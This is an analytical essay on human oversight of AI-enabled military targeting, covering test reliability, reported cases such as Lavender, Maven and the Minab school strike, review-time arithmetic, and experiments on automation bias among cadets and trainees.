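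One example in the War on the Rocks article is the 2015 American strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. A member of the aircraft's crew asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. The man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile. Anyone who stopped to examine his answer could have seen that it was circular. It is therefore worth asking people for their reasons even when they have little insight into their own minds, because others can check those reasons.

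In *AI, the Box, and the Black* (Lieber Institute, 2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, defends the double standard. He argues that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's mistake, whereas an AI's mistake may remain unexplained. Kovite's evidence weakens this contrast, since a person who explains a mistake may be guessing. Bonezzi and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to stricter standards of transparency than less accurate humans. The psychology writer Young replies that someone must first show that the algorithms are more accurate. Showing this for a targeting system requires tests.

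### What a 95% record means for one building

Suppose that in trials the system recommended 1,000 buildings as command posts and was right about 950 of them. If the trials resembled the analyst's situation and she knows nothing else, 95% is a sensible first estimate of the chance that the two-storey building on the edge of the town is a command post.

But the 50 errors may not be spread evenly. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 buildings had an aerial and a generator and stood in a town where relief agencies were working, and the system was wrong about 20 of them. It was then right about 50% of buildings of that kind, compared with about 97% of the other 960. The analyst's building is one of that kind. If her training covered this breakdown, she will send a drone to look before she approves anything, whether or not the system gives an explanation. She could not have learned this from the 0.92 score,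 since even a calibrated score can be far too high for one type of building.

Breaking down the record leaves fewer cases behind each error rate, which makes the rates less certain. Twenty errors in 40 cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If the analyst also wants the figures for two-storey buildings, or for winter, she may be left with three cases or none. No trial contained this exact building, so at some point she has to judge which of the tested buildings it most resembles.

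She should also ask what the 95% measures. It might mean that the system classified 95% of command posts and 95% of other buildings correctly. If it then searched a district with 10 command posts and 1,000 other buildings, it would flag nine or ten of the command posts and about 50 of the other buildings, so only about one recommendation in six would be right. With the same test result, a recommendation can be nearly certain to be right or probably wrong, depending on how rare command posts are in the area searched.

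In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood warns more generally against single scores. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, and less often there if a trained marine keeps it clean. He therefore thinks testers should ask whether a system is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. He also describes "predictable misbehavior". For example, an anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source it detects, military or civilian, so if someone fires it in the wrong place, it can hit a civilian transmitter while working exactly as designed.

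Even a detailed record of identifications does not include the families living next door to a target or the clinic that opened last week. It also cannot show whether the commander should hold back from a lawful strike, which Wood and Rebera treat as a matter of practical judgement.

### When the test record no longer fits

Boothby raises the problem of rare errors. A system may pass its tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons, and the same reasoning may later lead to a disaster. If a certain kind of mistake occurs on average once in every 1,000 recommendations, a trial of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not including it. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* puts the American campaign against Iran in 2026 at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. If a system with that flaw had recommended every target, it would have sent about 13 strikes to the wrong place.

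Defenders of testing can answer that good testers choose cases deliberately instead of only sampling at random. They can collect relief offices, radio stations and clinics and see which ones the system misclassifies. They can also use explanations in the laboratory, as Wood recommends, and discover before any operation that the model relies too heavily on aerials. This seems a more dependable way to find a rare flaw than hoping a tired analyst will spot it in one explanation out of a thousand. But it works only for flaws that testers think to look for, and an explanation might still expose one they missed.

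Another problem is that test results may not hold in conditions unlike those tested. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental target recogniser that the US Air Force had given images of a single missile, taken at an oblique angle. When the images came from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right about 25% of the time. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program was still 90% confident. An operator who relied on the old test results or the confidence figure would have been badly misled.

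Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, propose limiting this danger by fielding systems gradually, within clearly defined operating conditions, and testing them throughout their lives. An operator trained in those limits would know that a new sensor angle lay outside them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) also recommends tests with changed conditions and with inputs designed to confuse the system. Operators can also check results more easily when the task is narrow. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, the Air Force's Cropsey argues that people then keep a fairly good intuition of what the answer should look like. Limits on use help less when the change is hard to see. For example, if relief agencies have moved into former government offices, the sensors are the same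 and the streets look just as they did in the trials. Davidovic and Regan's paper and *Rethinking Technological Readiness* both treat explainability as something to consider alongside testing.

Frequent updates can make both the handler's knowledge and the test record out of date. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, said it wanted the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. War on the Rocks argues that constantly changing models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and that a 30-day limit leaves less time for evaluation. A handler who has spent a year learning one model's weaknesses may find that its replacement has different ones. She also cannot help train a general-purpose model that a company has already finished.

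Wood's proposal partly addresses this problem, because handlers would learn what each repair or retraining had changed. A military could also test every new version on a fixed set of difficult cases, let handlers try to make it fail, and keep the old version in service until they had finished. A 30-day schedule may not leave time for these precautions. Explanations have an advantage here because they come with each recommendation, however new the model is, although operators would have to relearn how far to trust them with each new version.

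A test record may become most misleading when the enemy adapts. Once the brigade's staff realise that aerials attract strikes, they can move their own aerial to a field and put a dummy on a school. The 95% then describes how the system performed against an enemy who had not yet learned to deceive it. Decoys also fool human analysts who work without software. Testers can play the enemy and try such tricks first, and a handler may notice that familiar patterns have changed. An explanation could also help, because an analyst who sees that a score depends almost wholly on one cheap, easily moved object has reason to suspect a decoy.

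Updating software is an obvious defence against an adapting enemy, and a Department of War memorandum calls for updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". But each update makes the existing test record less relevant, so a military that relies on testing must be able to test quickly and well. The same memorandum lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". The Pentagon's independent test office lost much of its workforce in 2025, and GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate*, which defends rigorous testing as a condition for using autonomous weapons, predicts that many machine-learning designs will fail such tests and that industry and militaries may then press for easier ones.

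## The case that speed and organisation matter more than explanations

Explanations and training do little good if an operator has no time to use what she has learned from them, or if her superiors have already decided how much doubt they will tolerate. Some scholars therefore focus on the conditions in which operators work. In their view, the pace of operations, the number of recommendations, the orders and the layout of the software shape a decision before anyone reads an explanation.

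Dorsey and Bo argue that having a person make the final decision does not make decision-support systems harmless, because speed, system errors and cognitive bias can all distort that person's oversight. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, call the result a "choice architecture", a setting that steers people's decisions while formally leaving those decisions to them. Speed leaves less time for each decision, scale increases their number, and a polished interface encourages people to leave the sorting and framing of information to the software.

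In the invented case, the two-storey building might reach the analyst as number 214 on a ranked list that the commander wants by noon. Accepting it takes one click, while rejecting it takes a written reason and a call to the officer who runs the list. She is free to reject it, but the deadline and the extra work favour acceptance, and a good three-sentence explanation about the aerial would not change that. Woodcock and Dorsey defend the delays that software removes, because staff use that time to check, doubt and consider the law.

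Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, puts the point in terms of human agency, the ability to make choices and act. Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in Geneva that debates about human judgement and control give agency too little recognition. Her policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), describes agency as spread between people and machines, and says some arrangements leave more room for the person than others. If so, assessing human judgement in a strike requires knowing both that a person approved it and how much the earlier steps had left for that person to decide.

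It is hard to deny that explanations are useless to people who cannot act on them. The stronger claim, that changing the tempo or the organisation would improve decisions more than explanations would, needs evidence.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Much of the argument rests on Israel's use of two systems in Gaza, Lavender and Gospel. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets, according to *+972 Magazine*. The magazine's account of Lavender relies on six anonymous intelligence officers, who said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. After staff checked a sample and found the system right about 90% of the time, the army reportedly told officers to treat its output much like an order. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day.

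The Israeli military disputed this in a statement that the *Guardian* published in April 2024. The military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is a militant. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently.

The military and the officers agree that the database existed but disagree about what it did. Their accounts of review times conflict less than they seem to, because the military described what its rules required and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination that officers then complete in 20 seconds. Review logs would settle the matter, but the army has not published them. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that without privileged access it is difficult to identify exactly what role such a system played in any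 particular use of force. The 20-second figure is therefore a serious allegation by insiders rather than a measured average.

If the officer's description is accurate, the number of targets cannot by itself explain the haste. Reviewing sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes. Even spending five minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 3,080 hours, which ten reviewers working ten hours a day could finish in about a month. The officers may have had other duties, and some strikes depended on catching a man at home, but the force could probably have found the staff for longer reviews if it had wanted them.

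The army also chose how much evidence it needed to mark someone as a Hamas operative, and *+972*'s sources said that the number of people marked depended on that choice. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) cites a *New York Times* investigation of December 2024, which found that Israel had loosened its rules for strikes and killed many more civilians as a result. The new rules let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike.

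An explanation would not have changed either setting. If the army had decided that a rating of 80 was enough, an operator who learned why a man scored 82 would still have been working under that decision. Explanations might have been more useful to the commander who chose the threshold, by showing what kinds of weak evidence were enough to meet it.

### Maven from exercises to Iran

The best-known claim of efficiency is for the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the American military. CSET reported in 2024 that the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the targeting performance of the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of about 2,000. The corps had developed its methods through exercises. The comparison shows how much work a small staff can do, but not how many of its targets would have been correct or how much checking the larger staff used to do.

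*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, and that staff used Maven to do in several minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that about 5,000 targets were engaged in 96 hours, 2,000 of them generated by Grok, xAI's language model. They also cite reports that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour.

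The high tempo is well established, but how much AI contributed is unclear, because "generated" may mean that software discovered a target or only that it retrieved an old one from a database and ranked it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that the systems help staff process vast amounts of information while humans decide what to strike and when.

### The strike on the Minab school

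On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Two official inquiries have investigated the strike, but only one has published its findings.

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible for the attack and that it was a war crime. According to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the mission found that American forces had acted on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission judged that they knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. According to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes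 in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News, the experts also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The US State Department rejected the mission's report. The mission's finding on verification does not depend on whether any software was involved.

The Pentagon began its own investigation in March. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The department had not released it by early December. Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg are the only source for its contents.

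The officials described a series of small failures. The military had listed the site years earlier as a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database. The site went into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this.

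AI therefore appears to have played a smaller part than the phrase "AI error" suggests. People made the mistake about the building years earlier, and Maven passed it into a fast process in which nobody corrected it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, the claim of over-reliance on Maven rests on the judgement of anonymous investigators, who presumably saw more evidence than outsiders.

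Neglect of the database may have mattered more than anything that happened in February. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that staff had repeatedly warned their superiors about unreviewed records. The agency was supposed to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, and it had hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Reviewing 200,000 of them once every five years would mean about 110 reviews every day in peacetime. This is one man's account, and the agency may have had good reasons to put other work first. But his account suggests that the shortage of attention began long before the war.

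The hurry on the day was also partly a choice. Unlike a mobile missile launcher, the building in Minab could not move. The pressure came from a plan to hit enough targets at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. Striking at once gives a real military advantage, but planners could have kept it for most targets and delayed strikes on sites with old records until somebody had looked at a recent photograph.

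A conventional explanation would probably not have saved the school. It would have shown the operator that the database listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but that listing was wrong. Showing the date of the last review might have helped more, if someone had the time and authority to act on it. Minab therefore supports the organisational view without quite refuting the case for explanations. It also gives some support to the case for training, since staff who expected Maven to catch outdated records had misunderstood what it did.

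### Seconds per recommendation

The time available for each review is the reviewers' total time divided by the number of reviews. Suppose a headquarters has 20 reviewers who each spend ten hours a day only on reviews, for a total of 200 hours. The table shows how much time each review gets if one reviewer sees each recommendation, or if four must check it, perhaps an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a weapons planner and a lawyer. The last column shows the time per recommendation for a single commander who also works ten hours a day and approves every one.

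| Recommendations a day | One reviewer each | Four reviewers each | Commander who approves all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 12 minutes | 3 minutes | 36 seconds |
| 10,000 (1,000 an hour) | 72 seconds | 18 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

Adults read roughly four words a second, so a 100-word explanation takes about 25 seconds. At 1,000 recommendations a day, the analysts in this example could easily read each explanation and still have time to check it. The commander would have 11 seconds left after reading it to think about the families next door. At 1,000 an hour, none of the four reviewers could finish the explanation, and the commander would get through about 14 words.

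These are averages. In practice, recommendations arrive in bursts, and one difficult building can take up a morning. Delegating approval can relieve the commander, but more junior people then make the decisions. Even so, one person in a headquarters may have no time to read explanations while another does. At the rates reported from Iran, the time available depends heavily on how many people do the checking, which is a staffing decision.

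Before the war, Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's civilian harm reduction teams by roughly 90%, people with direct knowledge told Bloomberg, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No member of such a team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions about the school.

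### Experiments under time pressure

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested several forms of AI assistance on people solving logic puzzles, with and without time pressure. Time pressure changed which forms were most useful. People who tended to over-rely on the AI also used the assistance differently from people who did not. A display that does well in an unhurried trial may therefore be unsuitable for a busy headquarters.

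Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, studied anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They found that extra time helped people move away from the AI's answer. In a further experiment, they allocated more time to cases where the AI's confidence was low. Together with an explanation, this improved the joint performance of people and the AI on cases where the AI was both unsure and wrong.

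The reviewers in the table could use that result to spend their 200 hours better. It would not help them when the AI is confident but wrong, because those cases would get the short slot. The result also suggests that time and explanations may work best together, in which case it is partly a mistake to argue over which matters more.

Neither study tested soldiers or strikes, and neither shows how the effect of an extra minute compares with that of an explanation in a real targeting cell. The strong version of the organisational view has therefore not been tested directly. Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly criticises legal and ethical scholars for often assuming that decision-makers will defer to AI recommendations. It considers both better targeting and careless approval plausible, and calls for rigorous empirical research on how the systems affect decisions in war.

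### Using explanations to save time

Defenders of explanations can reasonably reply that an explanation may save more time than it takes to read. If it cites an aerial on a building, for example, looking up who owns the aerial might take two minutes, while an open-ended check of the building might take an hour. An explanation can also be as short as "Last reviewed 2016", which takes less than a second to read.

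AI can also direct scrutiny to doubtful cases. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application that can scan reports and other unstructured data for signs that civilians or civilian infrastructure are at risk. Staff would find it very hard to review this material by hand because there is so much of it and targeting moves so fast. A person familiar with the matter said that after Minab, Palantir gave Maven the ability to re-review the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that it had already caught some anomalies. This is the company's side of the story, and it includes no figures for what the tool missed.

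Suppose such a tool flags 100 of 1,000 recommendations. The 20 reviewers could spend an hour on each flagged one and still have nearly seven minutes for each of the others. If 50 recommendations are wrong and the tool flags 40 of them, those 40 would get an hour each instead of 12 minutes. But the other ten would get less time than before, and reviewers may assume that anything without a flag is sound. Some Central Command staff reportedly made this error when they expected Maven to warn them. A tool that does flag stale records would make that expectation more reasonable, but it would also make reviewers less likely to notice the errors it misses.

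Software might do more good earlier, when nobody is in a hurry. A program that compares new satellite images with old target records could have sent the Minab file back to an analyst in any year after 2017. Its speed would help verification, because it would be reducing the backlog of reviews instead of adding to the queue of strikes. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the ideal arrangement, in which software handles technical detail and people spend more time on larger questions such as compliance with the law. They will get that time only if commanders use the hours saved for checking and not for more targets.

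### Redesigning the review

Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times). If they are right, adding another approval would do little, and reformers would have to change what happens before and during approval.

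ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, with waivers for operational commanders and an exclusion for time-critical defences. Five seconds may prevent a reflexive click, but it is only long enough to read about 20 words. That would be far too short for reviewing recommended targets, and ARI does not propose it for that purpose.

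A commander could instead limit the number of targets to what staff can properly review. If each building near civilians needs half an hour of staff time, 200 staff hours a day will cover 400 buildings, and the rest must wait unless the headquarters finds more reviewers. Some of the targets that wait will fire on somebody. But the limit makes commanders choose openly between more strikes and better checks, rather than leaving a tired analyst to make that choice by reading faster. It would also counter a danger that Woodcock and Dorsey see in the law itself, that high-tempo operations will gradually lower the standard for which precautions count as feasible.

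Other changes concern the organisation around the reviewer. Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend international rules or standards, as well as practical guidance and training to keep people assessing outputs critically. Nadibaidze and Bode (2026), in *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain*, address their advice to policymakers and developers as well as users, which fits the view that other people make much of an operator's decision. The account of Minab suggests some simpler fixes, such as connecting the system where analysts record doubts to the one that supplies targets, and restoring the staff who map where civilians are.

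Congress is also trying to find out what went wrong at Minab. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. Officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, and the House's 30 days would start only when it ends.

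## Whether military users trust AI advice too much or too little

An explanation can raise or lower an operator's trust in a system without making her any better at spotting its mistakes. Whether this helps depends on how much she already trusted the system. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right. A sceptical analyst accepts 50 of the right ones and one of the wrong ones. If explanations make her more willing to accept any recommendation, she might accept 80 right ones and three wrong ones, which may well be an improvement. A more trusting analyst already accepts 88 right ones and eight wrong ones. The same explanations might lead him to accept all 100, and he would do better with a display that made him more doubtful.

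So it matters which of these analysts is more typical. Reports of officers approving strikes in seconds suggest that the trusting analyst is, but officers may also approve quickly because of orders or deadlines. Experiments can separate trust from those pressures, and several have used military participants.

### The Patriot and Vincennes shootdowns

The usual examples of trusting a machine too much and too little come from American air defence. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them automatically if the crew allows it. In a 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services taught their crews to treat these similar systems in opposite ways.

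The US Army preferred to run its Patriot missile system in automatic mode because it was faster, and made that the default in its 2002 guidance. Training consisted largely of rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units misclassified friendly aircraft in two incidents, and three people died. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement, and confirmed it against a wrongly identified track. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission. A crew that could see the basis for a classification might have questioned it. But people who had learned to fire early and trust the system might have taken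 any explanation as confirmation.

Kahn and colleagues present the USS *Vincennes*'s shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 in July 1988 as the reverse of the Patriot cases, with the crew rejecting a correct identification by AEGIS, the ship's combat system. The Navy wanted people to make the decisions when using AEGIS. Several sailors work on identifying each radar contact, even when the system is in an automatic mode, and a training manual warns them that the equipment may be faulty. The manual dates from 1991, however, so it is weak evidence of what crews learned before the shootdown.

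The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) supports only part of this account. In his endorsement of the findings, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the ship's sensor data were accurate. He added that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, which remained a matter for human judgement. The crew therefore misread the system's data; they did not overrule a machine that had identified the contact as an airliner.

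*The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), describes how this could happen. Flight 655 was transmitting a civilian identification signal. The *Vincennes* also picked up a military signal, most likely from an F-14 fighter on the ground at the same airport, and an operator matched it to the airliner. The ship's computer then changed Flight 655's track number from 4474 to 4131. The captain later asked about track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of the American jet over the Gulf of Oman that by then had the number, but the ship's radar showed Flight 655 climbing.

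The official investigation never satisfactorily explained the false altitude reports, and the chairman doubted that the reports had determined the captain's decision, which he had less than five minutes to make. If Cox is right, though, the software contributed to the mistake by reassigning the number. According to Cox, the commander of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, concluded from his own radar and the lack of military emissions that the contact was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its more advanced radar, had a better picture.

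The *Vincennes* is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion. AEGIS had made no classification for anyone to explain, and the crew needed a display that clearly showed which aircraft they were discussing and whether it was climbing or descending. The chairman recommended adding such an altitude indicator. The case does suggest that explanations have limits, since a crew convinced it is facing a fighter may misread an explanation just as it misreads a radar screen.

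### Reliance and knowledge of AI

Accidents are too few and too varied to show how people usually treat AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia, France and Japan. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's.

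After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten tasks, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft in each. They gave an answer and then usually received advice, which they could use to keep or change that answer. The researchers told them the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

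Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to a peak of 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among people with the highest scores. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They interpret this pattern to mean that novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and those who know most rely on it about as much as they should.

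The curve alone does not establish this, because it includes every change of answer, whether for better or worse. The advice was right about half the time, no better than chance for a choice between friend and enemy, although participants could not know that. The fall to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people were better at telling good advice from bad, or only that they were less willing to change their answers.

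Another result from the study favours the first interpretation, at least for people who had done badly in practice. Among those with little background in AI, only about half of the changes they made after algorithmic advice corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most background. A high share is better evidence of appropriate reliance than a low rate of switching, because it shows people picking out the advice worth taking.

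Skill at the task mattered about as much as knowledge of AI. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% of the time for those who got none right. An analyst who is good at recognising command posts may therefore resist bad advice even if she knows little about machine learning.

People with above-average trust in AI were substantially more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the algorithm as well tested, but the description made less difference to people with below-average trust. Explanations might likewise have the least effect on operators who most need a reason to trust a good system.

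### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same ten tasks to 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so they came from every field of study, but fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

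Kahn and colleagues measured errors only on the five easier tasks, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. They called following wrong AI advice automation bias and rejecting correct advice algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Easier tasks with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of those tasks | 3.9% | 9.0% |
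| Followed wrong advice, as a share of tasks with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of all easier tasks with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The two sets of figures for wrong advice measure the same behaviour against different totals. The 3.9% and 9.0% are errors as a share of all easier tasks with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The regression uses only the 870 tasks with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice score, and background and trust in AI. About half of the advice was wrong, so both rates roughly double when only tasks with wrong advice are counted.

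The higher figures are more useful for targeting because they estimate how often people follow a wrong recommendation when they receive one. Even these figures may be too low, because the AI's wrong advice sometimes matched a participant's wrong first answer, and participants who kept that answer were not counted as having followed the AI.

The cadets' lower rate is encouraging for those who want to rely on human review. But 8.3% is still about one wrong recommendation in 12, even though the evidence was on the screen and the cadets had already reached a view without help. The 95% confidence interval is also wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%.

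### What counted as rejecting right advice

The figures for aversion look much worse. Participants seem to have rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Whatever made cadets better at resisting errors does not seem to have made them more willing to accept good advice. Kahn and colleagues draw this last conclusion, with the caveat that participants who kept their answers may have distrusted the AI or may simply have been confident in their own judgement.

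Another problem is that the published counts seem to include tasks in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The AI gave the advice in four of the experiment's nine conditions, so 236 cadets with five easier tasks each should have received AI advice about 524 times, which is close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues report. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and then got the same answer from the AI had no reason to change anything, yet she would count as rejecting correct advice.

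About 258 of the cadets' 516 tasks came with correct advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 229 of those as aversion. As a rough estimate, if cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, the cadet already agreed with the advice in about 199 of the 229. That would leave about 30 cases in which a cadet kept a wrong answer, out of about 59 chances to correct one, or roughly half. The same calculation for the public gives about 300 out of 380, or roughly 80%.

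These estimates are crude because time pressure probably made everyone less accurate than in practice. Cadets were much better at the task, so they had fewer wrong answers to correct, and the nearly identical rates of "aversion" could mask a difference in their favour. The evidence that cadets resisted bad advice is much stronger than the evidence that they refused good advice.

### Cadets' response to testing

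Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told the adviser was well tested, and 4.6% of the time when told it was still in testing. They changed their answers about as often for an AI adviser (6.5%) as for a human one (6.1%). The matched public sample changed their answers nearly as often when told the adviser was still in testing (11.4%) as when told it was well tested (11.7%).

This finding gives some support to those who favour testing and training. The cadets used information about reliability much as a good operator should, even though they were not told why the adviser had reached a particular answer. But they were given only a phrase describing the adviser's testing, with no error rate, and advisers described as well tested were right no more often than the others. A false assurance of testing might therefore sway cadets as much as a true one, which would be dangerous if a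 military shortened its trials but kept telling operators that its systems had passed them.

It is less clear why cadets followed wrong advice less often. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be responsible, since it includes classes on AI, but they say they cannot prove it. In their regression, background in AI, trust in AI and practice score did not predict who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways. They were mostly men, they all attended an American military academy while the public came from nine countries, and they answered in 2025 rather than 2022. To test whether training is responsible, researchers could assign some cadets to it at random and compare them with the rest.

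The opinions people gave in the survey were a poor guide to their behaviour. Cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general index of trust in AI, yet they were about half as likely to make an error by following its advice. People can like AI and want to use it without expecting it to be right. Their opinions on AI's accuracy matched their behaviour better. Cadets were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, while the public were more likely to agree, by about 27 points.

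### Australian trainees behind a remote weapon

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a 2024 Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In one series, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera, and in the other, a stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required positive identification of hostile intent.

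Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, which draws a box around an item and names it. Some of the labels were wrong. The researchers estimated how each feature of a clip affected the chance of a correct decision, meaning one that complied with the law and the trainees' orders.

Whether the labels were right, wrong or absent had no statistically significant effect, but the object the stranger carried often did. In the cabin series, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera, so they tended to shoot people they should have spared. A correct label reading "camera" might have prevented that error, but the researchers found no sign that labels helped or that wrong labels did harm.

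The researchers had warned the trainees that the labels could be inaccurate, and Dobos and colleagues think this may explain why the trainees ignored the labels. If so, the warning helped them disregard wrong labels but also led them to disregard correct ones. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer to rely on their own eyes rather than an unfamiliar tool. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so it cannot separate these explanations.

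The study was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of the labels. Swapping a rifle for a camera changed the outcome by about 3.4 on the study's statistical scale, and the estimate of the labels' effect was so uncertain that the study could easily have missed an effect one-eighth that size.

The Australian trainees could ignore the labels because the stranger was in plain view. An analyst who receives a recommendation about a building, based on intercepted radio traffic and months of vehicle movements, cannot tell what the building is by looking at the screen. She has less evidence of her own to check the advice against, so she may rely on it more than the trainees did.

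### What senior officers say they trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers who were more senior than the cadets and trainees. They were at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, and most were between 36 and 55. In October 2023, he asked them to imagine a large war in which the Army used a new AI-enabled technology. Each officer rated their trust in nine versions of it, from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy, regulation and effect on casualties, to estimate how much each affected trust.

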